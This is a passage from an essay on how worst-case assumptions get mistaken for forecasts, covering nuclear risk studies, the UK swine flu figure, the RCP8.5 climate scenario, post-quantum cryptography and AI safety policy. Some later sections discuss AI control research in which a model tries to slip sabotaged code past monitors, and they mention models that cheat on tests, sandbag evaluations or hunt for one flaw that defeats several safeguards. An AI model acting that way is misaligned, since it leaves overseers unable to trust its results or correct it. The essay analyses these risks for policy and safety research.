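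The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study after taking over the AEC's regulatory work. The study's summary estimated that events such as fires, air crashes and earthquakes were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. WASH-740 had lacked a figure of this kind, but critics soon objected that the study presented the new one with far too much confidence.

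In 1978, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study's margins of error were much too narrow. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Joint failures are harder to predict when they can share a cause. Suppose that two backup pumps each fail to start once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together about once in 900 attempts, roughly eleven times as often. An analyst with little data on shared causes would be much too confident if they just multiplied the two rates, and should give a wide range instead.

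The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the method but changed how it reported the results. In a later study of five plants, it gave the chance of core damage as a range of values, with the 95th percentile ten to a hundred times the 5th. It now describes probabilistic risk assessment as one of its most powerful tools. Its rules still include design basis accidents, so a plant has to survive a broken pipe even if analysts think the pipe will never break.

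Emergency planners can't work from the worst case alone. A paper in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public records argues that radiation estimates used to trigger an evacuation must be realistic, because evacuations are dangerous too. If planners exaggerate the danger from radiation but not the danger from the evacuation, they may move people who would have been safer at home.

### 65,000 deaths from swine flu

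*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the UK government's response, dates the country's first two confirmed cases of swine flu to 27 April 2009. Hospitals had to decide how many beds and drugs they might need before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was. In July, the government told them to plan for up to 65,000 deaths, which it called a reasonable worst case.

The planners reached that figure by assuming 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. At the lowest death rate they considered likely, 0.1%, the same number of cases would have led to about 19,000 deaths. The review's final figures were far lower.

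| | Worst case in July 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population who fell ill | 30% | about 1.3% |
| Share of those who died | 0.35% | about 0.06% |
| Deaths | 65,000 | 457 |

The worst case was therefore about 142 times the actual toll. It assumed about 23 times as many illnesses as occurred and a fatality rate about six times the actual one, and the planners multiplied the two. The same compounding of cautious assumptions inflated chemical regulators' estimates. The outcome figures are rough because many people with mild flu never saw a doctor.

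A planner who prepares for an upper limit of 65,000 deaths and sees 457 hasn't necessarily made a mistake, any more than someone who buys fire insurance for a house that doesn't burn down. Much of the press nevertheless judged the figure by its accuracy, as if it were a forecast. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported that the warnings "proved far too pessimistic".

The cost of this misreading is hard to estimate. The whole response came to £1.2 billion, but Williams (2010) reported that £654.75 million of that went on preparing for a flu pandemic, including deals with vaccine makers and stockpiles of drugs and masks. The planners also cut their figure as they learned more about the virus, from 65,000 to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. By the autumn, a newspaper still quoting 65,000 was wrong about both the government's plans and the likely number of deaths.

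After more than 100 interviews, Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective", according to CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*. But she found that ministers and officials had expected too much of the early modelling, when there was hardly any data. She also asked the government's chief scientific adviser to set up a group to review how planners calculate their scenarios.

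The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was more critical in a 2011 report on scientific advice in emergencies. It thought the reasonable worst case had encouraged sensational coverage, and it wanted the government to get the public used to hearing about the most probable scenario. It was also concerned that officials might be choosing worst cases to suit what they were willing to spend. Hine's review shows how this could happen. The existing flu pandemic plan had a worst case of 750,000 deaths, and she left ministers to decide whether to pay for preparations on that scale.

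Later guidance was more careful about what the figure meant. One document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) arrives at about 750,000 deaths by assuming that half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die. It warns that combining these figures can be misleading, because a pandemic is relatively unlikely to be both so widespread and so deadly. Another document from the Inquiry tells local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths and to handle anything worse with national help. A hospital manager could then plan for a severe pandemic without treating the most extreme one as the target.

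These documents were about flu, but a coronavirus caused the next pandemic. The inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A larger death toll in the flu plan would not have helped much, because the plan paid too little attention to stopping a virus from spreading.

### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate scientists need assumptions about future emissions to calculate future warming. In 2011, researchers published four standard pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that the atmosphere would be trapping by 2100. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century and coal use grows fivefold. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, put the resulting warming at about 4.3 °C by the end of the century.

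The pathway's designers wanted to see what very high emissions would do, so they set it at roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading designer of climate scenarios, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario and it was always meant like that".

Even the 90th percentile is easy to misread as meaning there is a 10% chance that emissions will be higher. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that the people who wrote the underlying scenarios never meant them to be equally likely. If ten researchers each write one scenario and nine of them happen to be interested in efficient technology, the tenth scenario doesn't have a one-in-ten chance of coming true.

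Many scientists went further and called RCP8.5 "business as usual". The phrase can mean that governments adopt no climate policies, as RCP8.5 assumes. For example, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems* uses it for a scenario "based on the absence of future efforts to reduce emissions". But most readers would take it to mean what will happen if we carry on as we are. Other scenarios also assumed no climate policy but had much lower emissions.

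Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" had some basis at first. Global emissions had risen by about 30% in the decade before 2011, and China was burning far more coal. Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, told Inside Climate News (*The Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming Tracks Closely With Actual Emissions*) that "business as usual" had seemed accurate for a while, but that people "got stuck" with old papers after coal use stopped growing so fast. By 2019, a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts focused on RCP8.5 (Hausfather, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*).

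In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published a comment in *Nature* that asked people to stop presenting the worst case for climate warming as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario, was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. Hausfather and a colleague had estimated that the world was heading for about 3 °C of warming. Hausfather and Peters did not object to studying extreme warming, and they thought governments had ample reason to cut emissions without treating it as likely.

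Later that year, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway as the best choice for assessing risks up to 2050, as *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) reports. They found that it matched the world's total emissions to date more closely than the other pathways did. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the pathways start from the same past and differ mostly in what comes later. Over the past decade, emissions have followed one of the middle pathways more closely. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Schwalm and his colleagues were writing about the next thirty years, while Hausfather and Peters were mainly concerned with 2100.

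Another defence is that emissions alone don't determine the warming. Thawing soils and burning forests may release more carbon than the scenarios include, and the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. The climate scientist Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasted Hausfather's 3 °C with the 3 to 5 °C usually cited before. These are good reasons to study a very hot world, but they don't make it the expected one or justify calling a set of emissions "business as usual". Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase, though he didn't think the dispute had much substance.

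### What the mislabelling did

Anyone who mistakes a worst case for a forecast will also overestimate how much people have achieved by avoiding it. If the world was heading for RCP8.5, then climate policy and cheap clean energy have already prevented about 1.7 °C of warming by 2100, because a middle estimate is now 2.8 °C. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) consider this figure far too high in *On the death of RCP8.5*. They compare today's estimate with the average of the older no-policy scenarios, about 3.5 °C, and get a reduction of 0.7 °C.

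It also gave opponents of climate policy something easy to attack. A White House order of May 2025 criticized US agencies for relying on RCP8.5, and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. The warning was accurate. A year later, after researchers replaced the pathway with new ones, President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" That committee, the IPCC, had made no such admission and doesn't design the scenarios. But scientists had spent years describing RCP8.5 as if it were a forecast, which made the claim easier to believe.

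Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) present the replacement in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They now consider emissions as high as those in the old top pathway "implausible". Their seven new scenarios have plain names such as High, Medium and Very Low. In the High scenario, governments abandon climate policies and clean energy gets cheaper more slowly. Emissions are as high as the designers consider plausible, and warming reaches about 3.3 °C in 2100, with a range from 2.5 to 4.4 °C.

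Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the High scenario is not business as usual, and that the Medium scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, is not the most likely outcome. They expect High to be less likely than the middle scenarios, but they decline to give any of them a probability. They think that attaching probabilities to future emissions, as other researchers have tried to do, takes too many judgments on which the field doesn't agree.

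In September 2026, Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New York Times* about a new round of "forecasts" from climate scientists. Their link led to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), which explains a set of scenarios. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of how researchers have used RCP8.5, objected at once that there were no new forecasts. He was right about the word, and even Hausfather, who had helped correct the earlier mistake of reading a worst-case scenario as a forecast, had co-written an article that used it.

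### What kept worst cases and forecasts apart

Labels did little to stop people from reading worst cases as forecasts. WASH-740 had "highly improbable" in its subtitle, the British government called its figure a worst case, and RCP8.5 was designed to be near the top of the range. People who wanted to know what would happen used these figures anyway, mostly because they had nothing better. American officials did the same with the upper bounds they were given for chemical risks.

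Separate documents helped more when each contained a figure that its readers could use. Nuclear regulators have one set of rules for the accidents a plant must survive and a separate body of studies on how likely serious accidents are. A summary of pandemic modelling that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released puts the national worst case in a separate annex from the main discussion of what scientists know about pandemics. A reader who opens the wrong document can still mistake a worst case for a forecast, but a suitable document is at least available.

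Giving the two jobs to different people, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended, can backfire if the best estimate never reaches the people who need it. In climate research, energy modellers wrote the scenarios and climate scientists used them. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame the confusion on a breakdown in communication between the two groups. The modellers knew that RCP8.5 was extreme, but the data didn't always come with that caveat.

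The most useful remedy was to publish a probability, with a realistic margin of error, next to the worst case. The nuclear industry waited eighteen years after WASH-740 for the probabilities in WASH-1400, and critics then showed that these were more precise than the evidence allowed. Still, the NRC could correct a stated probability, which no one could have done with "exceedingly low", the AEC's 1957 description of the chance of its worst accident.

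### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who work on AI can't simply copy this remedy, because nuclear engineers had much more evidence. No reactor had suffered the accident in WASH-740, but pumps had failed and valves had stuck thousands of times, and engineers could combine those failures in a fault tree to estimate how likely that accident was. Flu planners could study the pandemics of the twentieth century. Climate scientists have long records of emissions and temperatures, and they agree on the basic physics.

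AI researchers have also recorded smaller failures, such as models that cheat on tests or side with their grader. But, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected, researchers have no reliable theory for calculating the chance of a catastrophe from a count of such failures. The nuclear engineers were too confident even though they had plenty of data on pumps.

Adversarial selection is a further difficulty, because a misaligned AI might look for a single failure that defeats several safeguards at once, as a flood can disable both backup pumps. Flu viruses evolve, but they don't study pandemic plans to find weaknesses.

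Climate scenarios are probably the closest comparison, because future emissions, like the future of AI, depend on what people decide to do. For the Medium scenario, climate scientists estimate a 90% probability of warming between 2.1 and 3.7 °C in 2100 and about a 2% chance of 4 °C or more, but they don't estimate how likely the scenario itself is. AI forecasters could similarly assume a certain level of capability and estimate the chance of catastrophe at that level, leaving readers to judge how likely anyone is to build such a system. This would be harder for AI, because climate scientists have tested their models against more than a century of measurements, while nobody has measured what an AI far more capable than people would do.

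## Whether costly policy needs a forecast

A longer key takes very little extra computation, so a cryptographer can choose one without estimating how likely the assumed attacker is. But replacing the encryption in all of a government's computers takes years and billions of dollars, and the people who pay for it want to know whether and when such an attacker will exist.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers fast enough to break RSA, and a similar method would break the other public-key systems in common use. Nobody has built one large enough, but governments and companies have begun replacing these systems with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that have no known quick solution even on a quantum computer.

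### Encryption for a machine nobody has built

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, defines post-quantum methods as ones designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. This is a design assumption with no date. The order then requires federal agencies' most important systems to use post-quantum methods to establish secret keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031.

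There is good reason to replace the keys before the signatures, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, but can't forge a signature until then. The order mentions the danger to recorded messages.

From 1 January 2027, anything new that the government buys for its national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Civilian agencies have a five-phase schedule from the White House budget office that runs until 2035, according to HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. NIST tells agencies to start with data that is particularly sensitive or must stay secret for a long time, and sets out how long less critical systems can keep the old encryption (Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal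 Post-Quantum Deadlines*). In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal move would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years.

Choosing sensible deadlines requires some idea of when a quantum computer able to break today's standard encryption will arrive. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely someone is to build one. On average, the experts gave a 28–49% chance within ten years and a 51–70% chance within fifteen. In the previous year's survey, the average for ten years was 19–34% (Mosca and Piani (2024), *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*).

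These ranges come from how the answers are read, not from margins of error. The experts chose from broad bands, such as 30% to 70%, and the average depends on whether you read each answer pessimistically or optimistically. Ivezic (2026), a consultant who reviewed the survey, points out that it had 37 respondents in 2023 and 26 in the latest round, so two or three people changing their minds could move the average a lot. Ivezic also notes that none of the 26 is based in China. After the survey closed, several papers sharply reduced the estimated size of the machine. But Ivezic thinks the difference between 28% and 49% doesn't matter in practice, since an organisation should act on either figure.

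### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the survey, has a simple rule for checking this. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration takes, and *z* the number of years until the machine exists. An organisation should act now if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

An organisation that starts replacing its encryption today will keep sending some data under the old encryption for *y* years, and the last of that data must stay secret for another *x* years. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives within *x* + *y* years, anyone who recorded that data can read it while it still needs to be secret.

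Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, migration takes 5, and the machine is 15 years away. The secrecy and migration periods total 30 years, so it is already too late to protect everything, and each year of delay exposes another year of records. A payment company also needs 5 years to migrate, but its data loses its value within a day, so its total is about 5 years. If the company were sure that the machine was 15 years away, it could wait ten years before starting to migrate.

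The survey gives a rough chance for each total. For an organisation with a total of ten years, the chance that the machine arrives within that time is 28–49%. Suppose that acting now costs an extra $10 million and would save $100 million if the machine arrived within the ten years. The expected saving is between $28 million and $49 million, so the organisation should act now on either figure. The experts' uncertainty would matter only if acting early cost between those two amounts. The organisation therefore needs a forecast only good enough to show whether the chance is above or below its break-even point.

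### An attacker from a different direction

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave more detail about the discoveries that had prompted that week's government warning. Researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they have moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin reported that the US National Security Agency has also told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up immediately.

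Organisations still had to migrate after the discoveries, but on a different timetable. Mosca and Piani had asked about quantum hardware, so their figures didn't cover the chance that an AI would find a mathematical weakness first. Organisations that had migrated early to guard against quantum computers are also protected against these weaknesses, because the new standards rest on different mathematics. That was partly luck, since nobody had chosen the standards with an AI attacker in mind.

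The new standards could also fail. CIRG expects others to improve Anthropic's separate attack on the mathematics behind them, but doesn't know whether the attack will ever become practical. It still recommends migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advises designers to make each scheme easy to replace, which is sensible because they may have assumed the wrong attacker.

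### Five classes of thief

Each increase in an attacker's strength adds a lot to the cost of protecting an AI model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

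| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber power on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top cyber power on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

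Nevo and colleagues thought that developers could not yet reach level 5, and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Someone who finds the most capable attacker far-fetched can argue for level 3 without rejecting the whole framework, and everyone can see which attackers that choice leaves out. Choosing a level requires a forecast of who will want to steal the weights and how badly, although the levels themselves are not forecasts. This is a much easier question than whether AI will destroy humanity. The ranking of attackers is also imperfect, because an employee with no budget may have access that a well-funded outsider lacks.

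### What the laboratories assume

AI companies have adopted graded assumptions of this kind in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set which safeguards a model needs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a security standard meant to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard explicitly excluded protection against sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company.

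In Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, the assumed skill of a thief depends on what the model can do. The framework recommends security at roughly RAND's level 2 for a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. A more capable model is worth more to a thief, so the developer should expect more skilled thieves to target it.

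Karnofsky has called such policies "if-then commitments". If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop. A company can make this promise without predicting whether or when the ability will appear.

But the company can keep the promise only if it has time to build the safeguards. Suppose level 5 security takes five years to build, and models worth a state's best efforts to steal are two years away. A company that starts today will be three years late, and one that waits for the test result will be five years late. This is Mosca's rule without the secrecy period, and it means the company still needs the forecast that the commitment seemed to avoid. The tests must also work, and a model might deliberately do badly on them to avoid new safeguards.

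Some researchers treat the model as the attacker. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested safeguards on the assumption that a capable model was trying to slip sabotaged code past its developers. A human red team devised the attacks, and the developers could use a weaker, trusted model to look for them. The researchers didn't need to know how likely a model is to turn against its developers, but they did need some idea of what such a model could do, because a safeguard that stops this red team might not stop a cleverer model.

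*How to Evaluate Control Measures for LLM Agents?* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, turns this into five levels, based on five hypothetical models of increasing ability. At each level, the red team may use only the attacks that a model with those measured abilities could carry out. This keeps safeguards practical, because developers don't have to protect against the best attack a person can think of when the model is too weak to carry it out. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a convincing case for controlling a superintelligent model would require research breakthroughs, and that people may eventually need a different approach.

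### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's approach is to avoid building superintelligence. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards it. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor runs above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times the 10²⁴ limit to train its 2023 model GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI models, but governments would prohibit research that makes superintelligence easier to build.

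In the treaty's own threat model, the attacker is a government or company that cheats. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to let inspectors monitor their chips. Sixteen H100s can perform perhaps 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a training run, so a cheat who stayed just within the limit would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. That margin is reasonable, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods could erode it, which is partly why they also want to restrict research.

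As in cryptography, assuming a strong adversary lets the designer work out how tight the limits must be for the treaty to work. The assumption doesn't show that anyone should sign the treaty. MIRI's case for signing relies on its forecast of extinction, along with the dangers of misuse and of conflict between states. It also depends on how much warning governments would get. With several years' warning of dangerous AI, they could wait and negotiate then, but MIRI expects that they might get too little warning or none.

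A supporter of the treaty needn't be as confident as Yudkowsky. Someone who gave extinction a 20% chance might well accept a very expensive halt, just as the organisation with $100 million at stake should act on a 28% chance. Critics who argue only that Yudkowsky's figure is too high haven't shown that the halt is a mistake. They would have to show that the chance is too low to justify a halt, or that the halt carries dangers of its own.

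### Resilience and robustness

In their essay on AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is dangerous to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Such a policy would become harder to enforce as AI became cheaper to build. It would also concentrate power in the organisations with permission, and many products would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly objecting to restrictions on who may have AI, rather than to a worldwide halt. But their objection about concentrated power also applies to a halt, because it needs an authority that can find and inspect most of the world's advanced chips.

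They don't think governments should compromise between the two forecasts, because a half-measure could be too weak to stop a superintelligence and still make an ordinary technology more dangerous. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For example, a government that worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks can help hospitals and power companies fix their software, which also protects them from attackers who don't use AI.

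Their other principle is robustness, a preference for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is also a form of worst-case thinking, because the policymaker asks what a policy would do if those assumptions failed, much as Yudkowsky asks designers to assume that each line of defence has failed.

The principle is a problem for a treaty that would be very costly if superintelligence turned out to be harmless or impossible, but it should also apply to resilience. If MIRI's forecast is right, better software in hospitals would do no harm, but it wouldn't save anybody. Judging policies only by whether they backfire will always favour a cheap measure that might be useless over an expensive one that might be essential. Robustness is a good reason to take the cheap measures first, but a government can't use it to determine whether they are enough.

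### Choosing the best worst outcome

Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all. The best known is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here is an example with invented values.

| | AI stays under control | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | +100 | −1,000 |
| Halt | +10 | +10 |

The worst result of continuing is −1,000 and the worst result of halting is +10, so halting is the better choice under maximin, however unlikely an escape is. Someone who compared average outcomes would choose to halt only if the chance of an escape were above about 8%.

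The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin absurd as a general rule. It would tell you to turn down a wonderful job in another city and keep a tedious one at home, because the plane to the new city might crash. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agrees that the rule is wrong for such cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends it only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

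- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The flight fails Gardiner's first condition for ignoring probabilities, because airlines have excellent accident statistics. AI may well meet that condition. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and if they are right, supporters of a halt can use this point against them.

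The other conditions are harder to meet. A person with a disease that advanced AI might cure cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. The condition that outcomes be realistic is open to the omnipotence charge again, since Cegłowski would say that an AI able to defeat everyone is no more realistic than a genie. Gardiner needs this condition because without it, an inventive enough person could use maximin to forbid anything. But deciding what is realistic requires at least a rough forecast.

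The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, much as Schneier did, that every option has a worst case. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle therefore forbids every option, including the precaution. The halt has a worst case too. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An airstrike on a nuclear power could start a war as terrible as the catastrophe the strike was meant to prevent.

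Suppose such a war would also count as −1,000. The worst outcomes of continuing and halting are now equal, so maximin doesn't favor either. A related rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and picks the option with the smaller gap. If the AI would escape, continuing can turn out 1,010 worse than halting. If the AI would stay under control and the halt leads to war, halting turns out 1,100 worse than continuing. Without the war, minimax regret favors halting. Including the war as a possibility, however unlikely, switches the result to continuing.

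People who use probabilities can respond in proportion. If the halt has a 5% chance of leading to war, halting is better on average only if the chance of an escape exceeds about 13%, rather than 8%.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein accepts that maximin can make sense when the probabilities are unknown, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. The move to post-quantum cryptography would probably qualify even without the survey. Whether a halt would qualify depends on its cost, which Scher and his colleagues at MIRI have to justify separately from their argument about the danger.

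### A bound across plausible theories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a middle course between using a single probability estimate and using none in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their proposal is a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI is about to take and blocks the dangerous ones. The guardrail weights many theories of how the world works by how well each fits the evidence. It then searches for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and evaluates the action by the chance of harm under that theory.

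Suppose, with invented figures, that the guardrail initially assigned ten theories a probability of 10% each, and that the evidence has left only three with more than a negligible probability.

| Theory | Weight now | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 40% |

The weighted average, which is the best single estimate, is about 1%. The guardrail's bound is 40% if a theory needs a weight of at least 1% to count as plausible, but 2% if it needs at least 5%, because the higher threshold excludes C.

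The cut-off limits the risk that unlucky evidence will make the guardrail discard the true theory. The chance that the true theory's weight will ever fall to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. A guardrail that discards theories only when their weight drops from 10% to below 1% therefore has at least a 90% chance of never discarding the true one. With a cut-off of 5%, the guaranteed minimum would be only 50%.

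The real chance of harm can't be higher than the bound as long as the true theory is still on the list, but it can be much lower. In this example, reporting the 40% as a forecast would overstate the best estimate by a factor of about forty. A guardrail that blocked every action with a bound above 5% would block this one, although it is probably harmless, and an AI under such a guardrail might get very little done. The bound also isn't guaranteed to hold if the true theory was never among the ten. Bengio and colleagues present their results as mathematics that needs a lot more work before anyone can use it on a real AI.

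They designed the method for a machine that checks actions one at a time, but a government could similarly ask its advisers for the highest and lowest chances of catastrophe on any theory they can't rule out. If even the lowest is above a policy's break-even point, the government should adopt the policy, and if even the highest is below it, the government should not. Mosca's organisation was in the first position, because 28% and 49% were both well above its break-even point of 10%.

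Whether to halt superintelligence is harder to decide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. With the invented values above and no risk of war, a halt becomes worthwhile once the chance of extinction reaches about 8%, which is inside that range. A government in this position would have to find out which of the experts' theories are wrong or, without that knowledge, decide how much it is willing to give up for safety.
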